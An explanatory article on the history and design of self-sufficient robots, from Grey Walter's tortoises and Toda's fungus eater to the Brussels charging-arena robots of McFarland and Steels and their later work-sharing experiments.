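# Self-sufficient robots and motivational autonomy

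## What is a self-sufficient robot, and why were such robots built?

A self-sufficient robot can obtain enough energy, and whatever else it needs to keep operating, without a person supplying it. A factory arm on a power cable is not self-sufficient, and neither is a toy car whose owner changes the batteries. In the early 1990s David McFarland, an Oxford ethologist (a biologist who studies animal behaviour, including what it does for the animal where it lives), and Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher, built a group of small robots in Brussels to study what self-sufficiency requires. The robots had to find the charging station themselves and divide their time between charging and other work.

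The project soon ran into a problem that Steels describes in *Intelligence with Representation*. A robot has no reason to leave the charging station if staying there keeps it running forever, because leaving uses energy and brings nothing in return. A programmer could add a timer that sends the robot out every ten minutes, but the reason for leaving would then be the programmer's and unrelated to the robot's situation. McFarland and Steels instead added lamps that drew on the same energy supply as the charger. The lamps left less and less energy for a robot that stayed in the station, but if it went out and dimmed them, more was available at its next visit. Steels argues that behaviour needs an environment that makes it necessary, so an engineer who wants motivated robots has to design that environment along with the machine.

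### Self-sufficiency and autonomy

Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, in the textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science*, define self-sufficiency as an agent's ability to sustain itself over extended periods, which for a robot mainly means maintaining its energy supply without human help. Their second definition, which is more useful, is that an agent is self-sufficient if it can avoid irrecoverable deficits. An energy deficit is how far the supply has fallen below its full or preferred level, and it becomes irrecoverable when the robot no longer has enough energy to reach a charger.

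Pfeifer and Scheier give the example of a robot that collects soda cans in an office. Collecting drains its battery, so it must sometimes stop to recharge, and cans pile up while it does. If it charges for too long, more cans pile up than it could clear even if it spent all its remaining time collecting. Pfeifer and Scheier count this as a failure even though the battery is full, because they treat neglected work as the same kind of deficit as an empty battery. In this broader sense, a self-sufficient robot must divide its time between activities it cannot do at once, as well as keep its battery charged.

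Self-sufficiency in a robot partly resembles homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps internal conditions such as temperature or blood sugar within the limits it can survive. The robot similarly keeps its battery charge between empty and full, but it has to travel to do so.

Autonomy is distinct from self-sufficiency. In everyday usage, which McFarland follows, it means freedom from outside control. A rover whose solar panels kept its battery charged for years would be self-sufficient in energy, but it would have almost no autonomy if an operator steered every metre of its path by radio. An office robot that chose its own routes and jobs would have considerable autonomy, but it would not be self-sufficient if a caretaker swapped its batteries every evening.

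The terms used in the literature can obscure this difference. For example, the roboticist Yannis Ieropoulos uses "energetic autonomy" for an agent's ability to stay viable for long periods without an irrecoverable debt in any vital resource. This is nearly what Pfeifer and Scheier mean by self-sufficiency, and it doesn't specify who controls the agent.

Pfeifer and Scheier think self-sufficiency makes a robot more autonomous, because a robot that finds its own energy does not depend on another agent for it. They are right that such dependence can give another agent control, since a caretaker who swaps a robot's batteries could refuse to do so until the robot cleaned the stairs. But self-sufficiency only removes control that works through the energy supply. The operator of a solar-powered rover would still control it if it had more solar panels.

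In their broader account, autonomy is a relation between two agents and a matter of degree. If agent A knows agent B's internal state and the laws by which it changes, A can bring B into any state A likes. The less A knows, the less A can control B, and the more autonomous B is relative to A. The same robot may therefore be quite autonomous relative to a passer-by and hardly autonomous relative to the engineer who wrote its program. Pfeifer and Scheier point out that learning increases autonomy, because a robot that changes with its own experience becomes harder for anyone else to predict. Ignorance may not be quite the right measure, since a machine with a faulty wire is also unpredictable, but the account explains why researchers who wanted autonomous robots also wanted robots that learn.

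### Walter's tortoises

The idea of a machine that feeds itself was forty years old when the Brussels project began. William Grey Walter was a physiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, best known for his work on the electrical activity of the brain. He suspected that the brain's abilities might come less from how many cells it has than from how richly they are connected. If so, even a machine with two interconnected elements should show a surprising variety of behaviour. By December 1949 he was demonstrating two such machines to the press. He called them tortoises and named them Elmer and Elsie, partly from the words "internal and external stability".

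Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* uses Walter's unpublished notes and photographs to reconstruct how his tortoises worked. Each tortoise had two vacuum tubes, two relays, a driving motor, a steering motor and a photoelectric cell that turned with the front wheel, so it always faced the direction of travel. In the dark, the steering motor ran continuously and the tortoise crept forward in loops. When the cell detected moderate light, the steering motor stopped and the driving motor went to full speed, moving the tortoise towards the light. If it drifted off the beam, the steering motor started again and brought it back. Biologists call this steering by light phototaxis. A very bright light restarted the steering motor at half speed, and the tortoise veered away. If the shell touched an obstacle, the two tubes began to oscillate, and the tortoise butted and turned without responding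 to light until it was clear.

Walter used the reaction to bright light to make the tortoises recharge. He built a hutch that contained a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger. A tortoise with a fresh battery turned away from the lamp because it was too bright. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers lost some gain, so the lamp no longer set off the avoidance reaction and the tortoise ran up to it and into the hutch. There the charger disabled its movement until the battery was full. Then the lamp repelled it again, and it left. The tortoise needed no battery gauge to get it to the hutch, because the weakening battery itself changed how the machine responded to light.

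This may never have worked from start to finish, although popular accounts say it did. A 1950 BBC newsreel said that Elsie automatically returned home to charge when her batteries began to fail. A Carnegie Mellon University web page, *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, describes the tortoises dancing near the hutch until the battery ran low and then going in. Holland found no record of a tortoise completing the whole cycle. He concludes that somebody had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering for the newsreel so that she would go straight to the hutch. Two time-exposure photographs do show her finding her way into the lit hutch, but they don't show that she recharged, and their surviving caption mentions only goal-seeking.

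Walter himself acknowledged in *The Living Brain* (1953) that most of the tortoises, left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside", their energy spent searching for light or struggling with obstacles and each other. At some point the lamp set the hutch on fire, and nobody ever fitted a charger to the replacement. Walter's pessimistic estimate deserves more trust than the newsreel, because he had a flair for publicity and would hardly have kept a success to himself. Still, the gap in the archives does not prove that no tortoise ever completed the cycle.

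The tortoises had few immediate successors. Boden's *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* describes them as models of purpose and learning, and notes that Walter also built a device to imitate the "innate releasing mechanism", ethologists' term for an inborn readiness to respond to a particular stimulus in a particular way. Professional scientists nevertheless dismissed the tortoises as toys for nearly thirty years. The vulgar publicity put off some of Walter's colleagues, he never wrote an extended account of the theory, and the electronics of the time made it hard for others to develop the idea. Boden dates the revival of interest to the late 1980s and the rise of behaviour-based robotics. In this approach, engineers connect sensors to motors through several simple control processes that run at the same time, and the robot's overall behaviour arises from how these processes interact with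 the surroundings. The robot has no central model of the world and no planner that uses one.

### Toda's fungus eater

The other forerunner is the fungus eater, an imaginary robot that mines uranium alone on a distant planet. Every movement uses energy, and its only source of energy is a wild fungus that grows here and there on the ground. If its store of fungus runs out, it dies. The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda introduced the robot in a Hokkaido University report, *The design of a fungus-eater* (Toda, 1961). The library record gives the report's subtitle as "a model of human behavior in an unsophisticated environment".

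Toda's robot has a single goal, which Toda and Miyamae (1967), in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, define as collecting as much uranium as possible over its lifetime. The robot eats only because it must stay alive to collect uranium, but an observer who saw it eating a lot of fungus might wrongly conclude that its goal was survival. Toda and Miyamae use the case to distinguish two kinds of value that, in their opinion, decision theory had tended to treat as one. Uranium is valuable as an end, while fungus is valuable only as a means to more uranium.

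The simplest version of the problem is small enough to solve by hand. The robot travels along a chain of junctions, and each stretch between junctions costs one unit of fuel. On any stretch there is a probability *p* that a lump of ore appears on one path and a fungus on the other, so that the robot can have only one of them. A fungus contains *a* units of fuel. If the robot can die only of starvation, the best rule depends on the product *pa*:

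- if *pa* < 1, always take the ore;
- if *pa* > 1, always take the fungus.

The reason is that one fungus fuels *a* further stretches, on which the robot will find *pa* lumps of ore on average. If a fungus provides three units and the chance of a find is one in four, the product is 0.75, so the robot would give up one lump of ore for an expected three quarters of a lump. It should ignore the fungus and mine until its original supply runs out. If the chance is one in two, the product is 1.5, and it should eat the fungus. The rule then has the absurd consequence that an immortal robot gathers an infinite stock of fungus before it touches any ore, which Toda and Miyamae admit is a mathematical fiction. A robot with a fixed lifespan instead stocks up until it has about enough fuel to last to the end, and from then on it only mines.

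Toda and Miyamae used the robot to study how people organise their behaviour over time. They proposed to work out the best possible behaviour for a very simple creature in a very simple world, compare it with what people do in the same game, and then make both creature and world more lifelike. The early results were mixed. In a harder version, where ore and fungus turned up independently and the robot's life was finite, most student players followed a clear but wrong rule. They kept their fuel roughly in proportion to the time they had left and ignored changes in the probabilities. Toda and Miyamae gave this result little weight because the display sometimes malfunctioned, and its size and colours may have distracted the students. They report that the model predicted players' behaviour well in a later experiment with a simpler game.

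*Embodied Cognitive Science* later took Toda to be urging psychologists to stop testing memory, perception or learning in isolation and to study complete creatures, however simple, that must see, move, choose and feed themselves in one body. Pfeifer and Scheier add that this is their own interpretation and that Toda might not agree. The documents from the 1960s support about half of this interpretation. *Purposive Systems* (Massengill, 1964), the final report on a United States Air Force contract on which Toda had worked, rejects studying aspects of behaviour in isolation in the hope of someday fitting them together. It calls instead for one comprehensive theory in the language of purpose, but by this Massengill means decision theory, the mathematics of choosing the best act under uncertainty. Roboticists added the emphasis on a physical body a generation later. One of them, Pfeifer (1994),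 named his experimental machines the "New Fungus Eaters".

### The Brussels project

Around 1990 McFarland and Steels set out to rebuild Walter's experiment at the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. McFarland brought the ethologist's view of motivation as internal states that depend on an animal's bodily condition and on what it perceives, and that change the strength of its behaviour. Steels, an early advocate of behaviour-based robotics, brought that approach to the project. Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land* lists McFarland among the team behind a later robot meant to run on slugs.

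Steels and McFarland's first robots were similar to Walter's tortoises. They wandered about, steered towards light and slid into a charging station, but they were built with Lego parts and digital electronics instead of relays and vacuum tubes. Unlike the tortoises, they could also monitor how much energy remained in the battery. Once this worked, Steels and McFarland added the competing lamps, which gave the robots a reason to leave the charger.

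The lamps also reversed Toda's arrangement, in which the fungus eater feeds itself so that it can go on mining ore. A Brussels robot pushes against lamps so that there will be something to feed on, and this work has no further purpose. The experimental question is therefore whether these robots managed to keep themselves running, and how they came to divide their time between work and charging. The philosophical question is whether a machine that works to meet its own needs has purposes in a fuller sense than one that does a job somebody else has set, even if both make exactly the same movements. Many people would say it does, but this is much harder to settle, as is what "its own needs" could mean for a machine whose battery, charger and lamps all came from its designers.

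## How did the Brussels robots work, and what did they do?

Steels gives the fullest account of the robots in *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*, a paper for a 1994 conference in Brighton. The robots' arena held the charging station, the boxes that housed the competing lamps, and some ordinary obstacles.

The charging station had two disks on poles, and each robot had one charging rod sticking out at the top and another at the bottom. When the rods touched the disks, current flowed into the batteries without any command from the robot's program. If a robot knocked repeatedly against one of the boxes, the lamp inside dimmed but then slowly recovered, so a robot could never finish dimming the lamps. When all the lamps were fully on, they drained even the energy stored in the station. *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (Steels, 1995) calls the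 lamps parasites that regrow.

A pocket computer inside each robot's Lego body ran the control program, and a separate circuit board handled most of the communication with the sensors and motors. Each robot had one motor for the left wheel and another for the right, and it steered by running one faster than the other. Bumpers detected collisions, infrared sensors detected nearby objects, and another sensor measured the energy left in the battery. The charging station gave off blue light and the boxes yellow. For each colour, a robot had one light sensor on its left and one on its right, behind filters that blocked the other colour.

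### Six behaviour systems

The control program consisted mainly of six parallel processes of the kind typical of behaviour-based robotics, which Steels calls behaviour systems. Each one changed the robot's movement by raising or lowering the speeds of its two motors.

The forward movement system kept the robot rolling. At every step it compared each motor's speed with a default speed and added part of the difference. To use invented figures, if the default is 100, the current speed is 60 and the system adds a tenth of the difference each time, the speed rises to 64, then to about 68, and so on towards 100. A robot that had slowed down or gone into reverse therefore returned gradually to its normal speed.

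When a front bumper hit something, touch-based obstacle avoidance pushed both motors strongly into reverse, one more than the other, so the robot backed off and turned away. The rear bumpers made the robot jump forward if it hit something while reversing or if another robot ran into it from behind. The retreat needed no instruction to end it, because forward movement was still acting on the motors and brought them back to the default once the bumper was free. If something touched the robot at the front and back at once, the two influences cancelled and the robot did not change its movement. Steels lists this as a side effect but doesn't mention whether it ever left a robot stuck.

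To avoid obstacles before hitting them, each robot sent out infrared light and measured how much came back. An obstacle on the left made it veer right, one on the right made it veer left, and one straight ahead made it back up. The program subtracted the normal background level so that only unusual readings had an effect. This was more efficient than bumping into things, but reflected infrared shows only roughly where objects are, so the robots kept their bumpers as well. In a crowded part of the arena, there was so much reflection that a robot would leave the area. Steels's team therefore added a mechanism that reduced the emitted infrared when a lot of it came back and increased it again when little did.

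The system that attracted the robot to the charging station compared the blue light reaching the robot's two sides. The wheel on the darker side sped up and the other slowed down, which turned the robot towards the light. When both sensors received the same amount of light, the system had no effect and the robot drove straight on. Although nobody had programmed it to, the robot zigzagged towards the station because its position relative to the light kept changing as it moved and corrected its course. Attraction to the boxes followed the same rule, using the yellow sensors.

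The last system halted the robot while it was charging by subtracting enough from the motor speeds to cancel its forward movement. The robot had no sensor for the incoming current, so it inferred the current from how its battery level had changed over a short period. (Steels uses the terms energy inflow and energy availability rather loosely here, which would make it harder to rebuild the robot from the paper.) A battery draws less current as it fills up, so the halting influence weakened towards the end of a charge until forward movement prevailed and the robot drove out of the station, even though the program had no rule telling it to leave when its battery was full. It also left early if the lamps took so much energy that little was left for charging.

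Steels (1994), in *Mathematical analysis of behavior systems*, treats each behaviour system as a dynamical system, whose state changes over time according to fixed laws. It reaches equilibrium when the robot achieves the behaviour. The equilibrium for forward movement is the default speed, and for attraction to a light it is equal brightness on both sides. Neither equilibrium is defined in terms of the charging station or the battery, but together the two behaviours help the robot reach the station and charge its battery.

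### Adding up the influences

The team wrote the program in PDL, a language designed for this kind of control. At the start of each cycle, the program froze the current value of every quantity, such as a motor speed or a sensor reading. Each process read the frozen values and contributed amounts to add or subtract. At the end of the cycle, the program summed these changes, sent the new speeds to the motors and read the sensors again. It repeated this cycle many times a second. Since every process worked from the same frozen values, none had to wait for another to finish. *The Robot Ecosystem*, a later account of the same arena from Constructor University, also describes the effects on the motors as added together, with no global control.

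As an invented example, suppose forward movement adds 10 to both motors. A blue light on the left adds 6 to the right motor and subtracts 6 from the left, while an obstacle on the left adds 4 to the left motor and subtracts 4 from the right. The totals are 8 for the left motor and 12 for the right. The robot therefore still curves left towards the light, but less sharply than it would without the obstacle, whereas a program that had to choose one behaviour would either approach the light or avoid the obstacle.

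Many researchers at the time thought that a robot's activity consisted of separate actions that excluded one another, and that it therefore needed an action selection mechanism to pick the best one at each moment. Steels replies that the separate actions are partly an observer's impression. A robot's avoidance system keeps running while it crosses an empty floor, but the robot does not seem to be avoiding obstacles because the system has nothing to react to.

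Steels's design also differed from the subsumption architecture of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in which one behaviour system can block the signals of another. Obstacle avoidance in a subsumption robot would switch off forward movement during a retreat, whereas forward movement stayed on in a Brussels robot and the designers had to make the retreat strong enough to overpower it. For this reason, Steels calls his design a cooperative architecture.

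Adding up influences doesn't guarantee a sensible compromise. A robot equally drawn to a blue light on its left and a yellow light on its right would drive straight ahead between them, towards neither, because the two influences would cancel. Steels does not report such a case, and in a real arena small irregularities would usually break the tie. The strength of each influence also matters, and Steels acknowledges that whoever adds a new behaviour system must make sure that its effects are compatible with those of the existing ones. The designers of the Brussels robots settled many conflicts beforehand by choosing these strengths, whereas a selection mechanism would settle them while the robot is running.

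### Parking and pushing boxes

The robots could park in the charger, although none of the six systems was a parking system. The blue light drew a robot towards the station, but Steels explained in his 2003 paper that the light was too diffuse to guide the robot precisely between the walls. The robot usually hit a side of the station, backed off and turned slightly, and the light drew it in again from a different angle. After one or two attempts it ended up between the disks, and the halting system kept it there.

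The robots came to push the boxes in a similar way. The yellow light attracted a robot, which arrived with enough momentum to bump into the box. Obstacle avoidance made it retreat, but the lamp was still shining, so it came back and bumped the box again. Each knock dimmed the lamp a little, until the light was too weak to attract the robot and it wandered off. At a bare wall, the same avoidance system turned the robot away, and no light drew it back.

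Steels's 2003 paper includes a plot of the robot's motor speeds and infrared readings over time during one such approach. The robot accelerates to its default speed and moves in a straight line. When its sensors detect the box, it begins to zigzag, then hits the box, retreats and returns.

Constructor University points out that leaving the number of bumps unprogrammed had a practical advantage, because the number varied with the strength of the lamp. A robot programmed to knock five times would leave a strong lamp half lit and waste energy on a weak one.

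Steels calls both behaviours emergent, meaning that they result from several systems interacting with the surroundings and that no separate part of the program produces them. The behaviours still depended on the team's design choices. The team put the blue light where it would lead a robot into the charger, and they built lamps that dimmed when something knocked against the box. Steels says he could have programmed parking explicitly but had no need to.

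The robot had no information about why its behavior was useful. Steels notes that it did not model the physical processes involved. Nothing in its program recorded that a dimmer lamp meant more energy at the charger. The designers knew that the arena's wiring created this connection, but the robot would have pushed the boxes the same way if someone had cut the wire.

### Energy debt and energy drain

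A robot's surroundings determined most of its visible behaviour. It retreated when it hit something and halted when current flowed. But it could see both lights at once, and the better one to follow depended on its battery and on how much energy the charger could supply. Steels therefore added two motivations, internal states of the kind that ethologists describe in animals.

One of them, energy debt, measured how much energy the robot's battery lacked. It rose as the battery ran down and fell during charging, and Steels compares it to hunger in animals. The program multiplied the attraction to blue light by the energy debt, so if the debt doubled, the same difference in light between the two sides made the robot turn twice as strongly towards the station. At zero debt, blue light had no effect. This number in the program played the role that the weakening battery itself had played in Walter's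 tortoises.

The other motivation, energy drain, rose when a robot at the charger still needed energy but the charger had little available. The program multiplied the robot's attraction to the lamps' yellow light by this value. Steels intended energy drain to fall as the robot put the lamps out. The robot could not measure its success directly, so the program used yellow-light readings that coincided with bumper contacts, which normally happened only when the robot was hitting a box.

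These two quantities produce the basic cycle of a self-sufficient robot: work, find fuel and refuel. When the robot's battery is low, its energy debt is high, so it responds strongly to blue light, zigzags to the station, and parks after a failed attempt or two. Current flows in and the robot halts. If the lamps have recovered since they were last dimmed, the charger soon runs short, and the current drops before the battery is full. Forward movement then outweighs the halting influence, and the robot rolls out of the station.

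By this time the shortage has raised the robot's energy drain, so yellow light attracts it strongly. It finds a box and knocks against it until the lamp dims. Its energy drain falls as it does so, but its energy debt rises because driving uses energy. Once blue light attracts it more strongly than yellow light, the robot returns to the station. The charger now has more energy available. As the battery fills, the energy debt falls and the current tapers off, and the robot leaves, this time with a full battery. Meanwhile, the lamps slowly recover.

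The two motivations acted on the motors at the same time, and the robot's direction depended on how strong each was and which lights were in view. No part of the program compared the motivations and chose between them. Steels regards this as an advantage because it keeps the robot opportunistic. A robot on its way to the charger may pass a box and push it before moving on, without having to revise a plan. Still, the two motivations did much of what an action selection mechanism is supposed to do. Something in the robot had to determine which light to follow, and Steels himself describes the choice between the two lights as an exception to the rule that the environment decides.

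The cycle could fail when a robot leaves a depleted charger. Its battery is still low, so its energy debt is still high and the blue light continues to attract it. It will go and dim the lamps only if its energy drain is high enough for the yellow light to attract it more strongly. Otherwise, it could turn round and drive back into the depleted charger. Whether this happened would depend on the strengths the designers chose, and Steels doesn't discuss the problem.

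His description also suggests that the robots responded to shortages rather than preparing for them. Energy drain rises when a robot that needs energy finds too little at the charger. A robot that has just filled its battery has little energy debt and little energy drain, so neither light attracts it much, and it wanders. It starts working on the lamps only after the charger has failed to supply enough energy. In later experiments, Steels and his colleagues added an adjustable work parameter, which each robot changed according to how its last recharge had gone.

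### Results

Steels gives the results in one short paragraph of the 1994 paper. He reports that his team had implemented the complete ecosystem, with all the behaviours he describes, and had shown that it worked. Observers who didn't know the design thought the robots were cooperating, although nobody had explicitly programmed them to cooperate.

While one robot sat in the charger, another went round dimming the lamps, which left more energy for the one that was charging. Then they changed places. The robots' six behaviour systems registered another robot only as an obstacle that reflected infrared or hit a bumper. Each robot responded to its own battery, the lights and the charger, and its actions helped the other robot because they shared an energy supply.

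The observers' impression is therefore weak evidence about what happened inside the robots. People readily describe machines in such terms. According to Cabinet magazine, those who watched Walter's tortoises credited them with fear and anger. Steels does not say how many people watched the Brussels robots or what he asked them. Their reports do suggest that the robots' activities fitted together in a way that looked organised, as he had hoped. He wanted to find out whether robots could cooperate because their environment made it necessary, without modelling each other and negotiating. His example from nature is a pair of birds that must take turns keeping their eggs warm and going out for food.

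Steels intended that no robot should be able to survive alone, because otherwise one robot could stay in the charger while the other dimmed the lamps and eventually ran out of energy. If the robot in the charger also depends on the other one's work, he argues, it is in its own interest to let the other one charge occasionally. He repeats in his 1995 account that the experiment was set up this way, yet the discussion in the 1994 paper says that the system "works with one agent as well as two".

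These statements can both be true if "works" means only that the behaviour systems ran as they should, or if the team used fewer or weaker lamps when it tested a single robot. The second explanation seems quite likely, because Steels builds up the experiment in stages. He begins with one robot that can gather energy and benefits from dimming the lamps, and only then adds the conditions meant for two. But he gives no lamp strengths and doesn't describe what happened to the lone robot, so we can't tell from the paper whether the two robots needed each other.

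The argument about self-interest also does not fully match the robots that Steels describes. Even if a robot would benefit from giving up its place in the charger, none of its six behaviour systems let it act on this, and it left when its own current fell. Steels had thought of several remedies. A robot could use sound to signal that it needed the charger, turn on an extra light at the station to help another robot find it, or turn the station's light off to keep a rival away. He says that his team had built an extension in which robots communicated and could leave the charger at another's request, and that this used the energy more efficiently. He gave no figures and left the details to a later paper.

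The 1994 paper contains few numbers. Steels doesn't report how long any robot kept going, how many runs there were, or how often a robot's battery ran out. He mentions that a sturdier version, able to operate for days in a row, was still under construction, so the prototypes had probably not run for nearly as long. He also reports no control condition. The obvious one would have been to switch off the attraction to yellow light and see whether robots that never dimmed a lamp ran out of energy sooner. Without this comparison, the claim that dimming the lamps kept the robots going rests on the design of the arena, which makes it plausible. But a robot also uses energy to travel to the boxes and knock against them, and nobody published a measurement of whether it gained more than it used.

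The omission matters because *The artificial life roots of artificial intelligence* (Steels, 1994) defines success in the field as building physical agents that can maximise their own self-preservation in a changing environment. By this standard, survival times are the main result a reader would want.

A later project shows that the measurements were feasible. In *Sharing a Charging Station in Collective Robotics*, Muñoz, Sempé and Drogoul let three robots share one charger for runs of up to an hour and plotted each robot's energy throughout. The plots show robots reaching the charger with between two and seven minutes' energy left, often because another robot had got in their way. In one run, all nineteen attempts to connect succeeded. Muñoz and colleagues nevertheless credit McFarland and Steels with the first reported experiments on self-sufficiency in robots. The Brussels paper is easier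 to defend as a first demonstration of a design than as a test of how well the robots survived. It shows that simple systems of this kind could run together on a real machine and produce parking and box pushing.

The accounts of the hardware also differ. In the 1994 paper, the station gives off blue light and the boxes yellow light. In Steels's 2003 paper, the station gives off visible light and the boxes infrared, at a different frequency from the infrared the robots used to detect obstacles. Constructor University describes a bright white light on the station and modulated light, which varies in a set pattern, in the boxes. The team rebuilt the robots several times, so the accounts may describe different versions. The principle is the same in each, since the robots only needed to tell the two kinds of light apart.

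The 2003 account of halting departs further from the original idea. In it, a contact switch on the charging rod turned on the halting behaviour, which became inactive when the battery was full or the station was empty. In 1994 Steels deliberately used no conditional statements, and the robot left the charger because one influence gradually became weaker than another. The 2003 version reads more like an ordinary rule for stopping and going. It may be only a looser description of the same mechanism, but the 1994 design is better evidence that a machine can do without such rules.

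### Behaviours instead of goals

Steels drew a general lesson about design from the robots. In the older tradition of AI planning, an engineer begins with a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. A planner for the Brussels arena might have the goal of a full battery and an action called "dock", whose precondition is that the robot is in line with the charger. It would also need an action to line the robot up and a way to check that this had worked.

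Steels recommends starting from the behaviours an observer should see, and building a system only for those that the other behaviours don't already produce. The Brussels robots show why this can save work. Touch-based avoidance kept them from getting stuck against walls, and it also helped them park and dim the lamps. An engineer who gave each goal its own module would have built three mechanisms where one was enough. The robots also needed no system for knocking boxes, because their momentum was enough. Steels allows that the robots achieve goals, if one insists on describing them this way, but he regards this as a side effect of the behaviours.

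This is a good argument against assuming that every goal needs a corresponding part in the machine, but a less convincing one against thinking about goals at all. Although the robot's program did not contain the goal of keeping the robot supplied with energy, the designers used that goal to decide which behaviours were desirable in this arena.

Steels concludes that his principles lead to robust working systems, and adds that only larger experiments could show whether they would scale up. The first claim is stronger than his evidence supports, because his team did not test a planning robot or a subsumption robot in the same arena, so we cannot know whether either would have done worse.

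By 2003 Steels saw the limits of the approach more clearly. He still thought it had worked well for robots that must move and react in real time, but for tasks that seem to require concepts and representations, he wrote, it "has not yielded very convincing results so far". His examples of what was missing include natural-language conversation and episodic memory, the memory of particular past events. He was not surprised, because several leading figures, Brooks above all, had argued explicitly against representations, and few people in the field had worked on them.

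Steels thought these critics were right about much of the older AI. Its programs manipulated symbols whose meaning people had to supply, and a central program that consulted a model of the whole world was too slow and fragile to control a moving body. But he didn't think this meant robots could do without representations altogether.

The Brussels robots had some representations, since energy debt and energy drain were identifiable numbers that stood for something. But on Steels's description, they kept no record of where the charger was or what they had found there last time. Suppose the arena had two chargers with the same blue light, and one had been empty on a robot's last visit. The six behaviour systems would draw the robot to whichever light was stronger, so it could keep returning to the empty charger. To avoid this, it would need some way to tell the chargers apart and remember which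 one had been empty.

Steels wanted robots to solve such problems by developing their own representations, rather than having designers write them in. He began with external representations, such as words, that a group of robots could come to share. Some of his experiments on this used the Lego robots from the charging arena. Groups of robots settled on common words for things around them, but Steels acknowledged that he had not yet shown that such words could help a robot plan or remember.

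## What happened when the robots had to learn how much to work?

The robots in the 1994 paper worked on the lamps only after the charger had run short. In a later experiment, which Steels describes in his 2003 paper, each robot kept a number called the work parameter, which affected how strongly the lamps attracted it. The robot had to find a suitable value on its own. If the value was too low, the lamps would take energy that the robot needed at its next recharge. If it was too high, the robot would wear down its battery to free energy that it had no room to store.

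Steels acknowledges that mathematical models of the best behaviour existed, based on costs and utilities, and that McFarland had worked on them. But the team could not calculate the parameter beforehand, because they did not know how the batteries in the robot and the charging station would behave as they charged, or how long a robot would take to reach the station from wherever it was. A robot that missed the charger twice before it parked used more energy than one that parked at the first attempt, and nobody could predict how many attempts a robot would need.

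So each robot adjusted its own parameter after a recharge, by a simple rule:

- if its battery was full and the station still had energy left, it lowered the parameter slightly and did less work in the next cycle;
- if energy ran short while it was charging, it raised the parameter.

The rule works without a model of the battery or a map of the arena. If a battery aged and took longer to charge, or someone moved the boxes further from the station, the parameter would adjust over the next few recharges. Steels says that a robot gradually optimised its cycle this way. More exactly, the rule leads a robot towards the least work that still fills its battery. That was a sensible optimum in Brussels, where dimming lamps had no value except the energy it released.

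The parameter also gave the robot a very small memory. After a poor recharge, the robot would be more strongly attracted to the lamps throughout the next cycle, so it could start working on them before the charger ran short again.

### Equal and unequal shares

Steels and his colleagues then put two robots with this rule in the arena together. Sometimes the robots shared the work equally. In other cases one robot ended up doing about twice as much work as the other, and this uneven split was stable. Steels calls both outcomes attractors, which are states that a system tends to settle into and return to after a small disturbance.

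He attributes the unequal outcome to a feedback loop. If robot A happens to work slightly less than usual, robot B finds less energy at the charger and raises its work parameter. B's extra work leaves more energy for A, so A lowers its parameter, and B has to make up the difference again.

This example uses invented numbers, not data from the experiment, to show the steps. Suppose the two robots must together do 10 units of work each cycle to keep the charger supplied. A robot that meets a shortage raises its work by 2 units, and a robot that meets a surplus lowers its work by 1.

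| What happens | Robot A | Robot B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robots share the work equally | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A slips by chance | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| B meets the shortage at the charger | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| A meets the surplus at the charger | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The total is 10 again, so neither robot faces a shortage or a surplus, and they stay at 3 and 7. B now does more than twice as much work as A because of one small accident.

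The outcome depends on the robots charging in turn. If both had encountered the shortage, both would have risen by 2, to 6 and 7. The surplus would then have lowered both to 5 and 6, and then to 4 and 5, where the shortage would return. The total would keep rising and falling, but the gap between the robots would never exceed one unit. The gap widens in the table because B turns the shortage into a surplus before A gets to the charger.

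The rule therefore suits a robot on its own, for which a shortage usually means that it has worked too little. With two robots, the other one may have caused the shortage. Neither has information about which robot dimmed the lamps, so each adjusts its own work in response to changes that the other has caused. A's program only lowers a number when there is energy to spare, though Steels writes that A "decides" to work less and describes a "social inequality" between the robots.

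The shares can become only so unequal. Steels points out that if B had to do too much, it would die, and A would then die too because nobody would be doing enough work to supply it. This assumes that A cannot keep itself going alone, as Steels's original design intended. It also shows only that extreme inequality can't last, not that the feedback loop would stop before both robots died.

The loop could also stop earlier, without either robot dying, if B's limited capacity pushed some of the work back to A. Suppose B has time for at most 8 units in a cycle. A is doing 2 units and B is doing 8 when A drops to 1. B cannot make up the shortage, so A experiences it too, and the rule raises A's work to 3.

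Neither limit explains why one robot did twice the work of the other. In the invented example, any two amounts that add up to 10 are equally stable. If B slipped from 7 to 6, A would encounter the shortage and rise to 5, then B would encounter the surplus and fall to 5, restoring equal shares. Steels calls the two-to-one arrangement an attractor. If so, something in the arena must have drawn the robots back to it after such accidents. B's limited time and the way the batteries charged are two candidates.

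Steels doesn't say how many runs there were, how many ended unequally or how he measured the work. The feedback he describes is a good explanation of how the shares could drift apart, but he mentions no experiment to test it. One test would be to lower the harder-working robot's parameter by hand and see whether the robots returned to their unequal shares. After a small change, they should return if those shares were an attractor, but often wouldn't if they had simply stayed wherever chance had left them.

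### Energy level as a learning signal

The work parameter changed how strongly a robot used its built-in attraction to lamps. Other experiments tested whether a robot could acquire such behaviours itself. *Discovering the competitors* (Steels, 1996) describes an ecosystem modelled on the physical arena, in which a robot had to discover that it could stay viable only by fighting the lamps. This is hard to learn from experience because knocking against a box uses energy at once, while the benefit comes later, at the charger.

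Steels used what he calls a selectionist mechanism, which generates variations in the robot's control processes and tests them, much as natural selection tests variations in animals. *A selectionist mechanism for autonomous behavior acquisition* (Steels, 1997) describes the variations as random couplings between sensor readings, motors and internal motivational states. For example, a coupling might make the robot turn towards yellow light when its battery is low. The mechanism selects among these couplings as the robot tries them out under increasing pressure from the ecosystem. The paper's examples come from simulation.

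Andreas Birk, who worked on the ecosystem at the Brussels laboratory and later in Bremen, had robots learn from their own energy level. In *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) describe one of his early experiments, from 1996, in which robots in a closed ecosystem learned to choose between recharging and fighting off the competitors. This was the same choice that the work parameter was meant to regulate. The robots valued each option by its "survivability", or how much it helped them to keep going. Wawerla and Vaughan give no run numbers and don't say whether the robots were physical or simulated.

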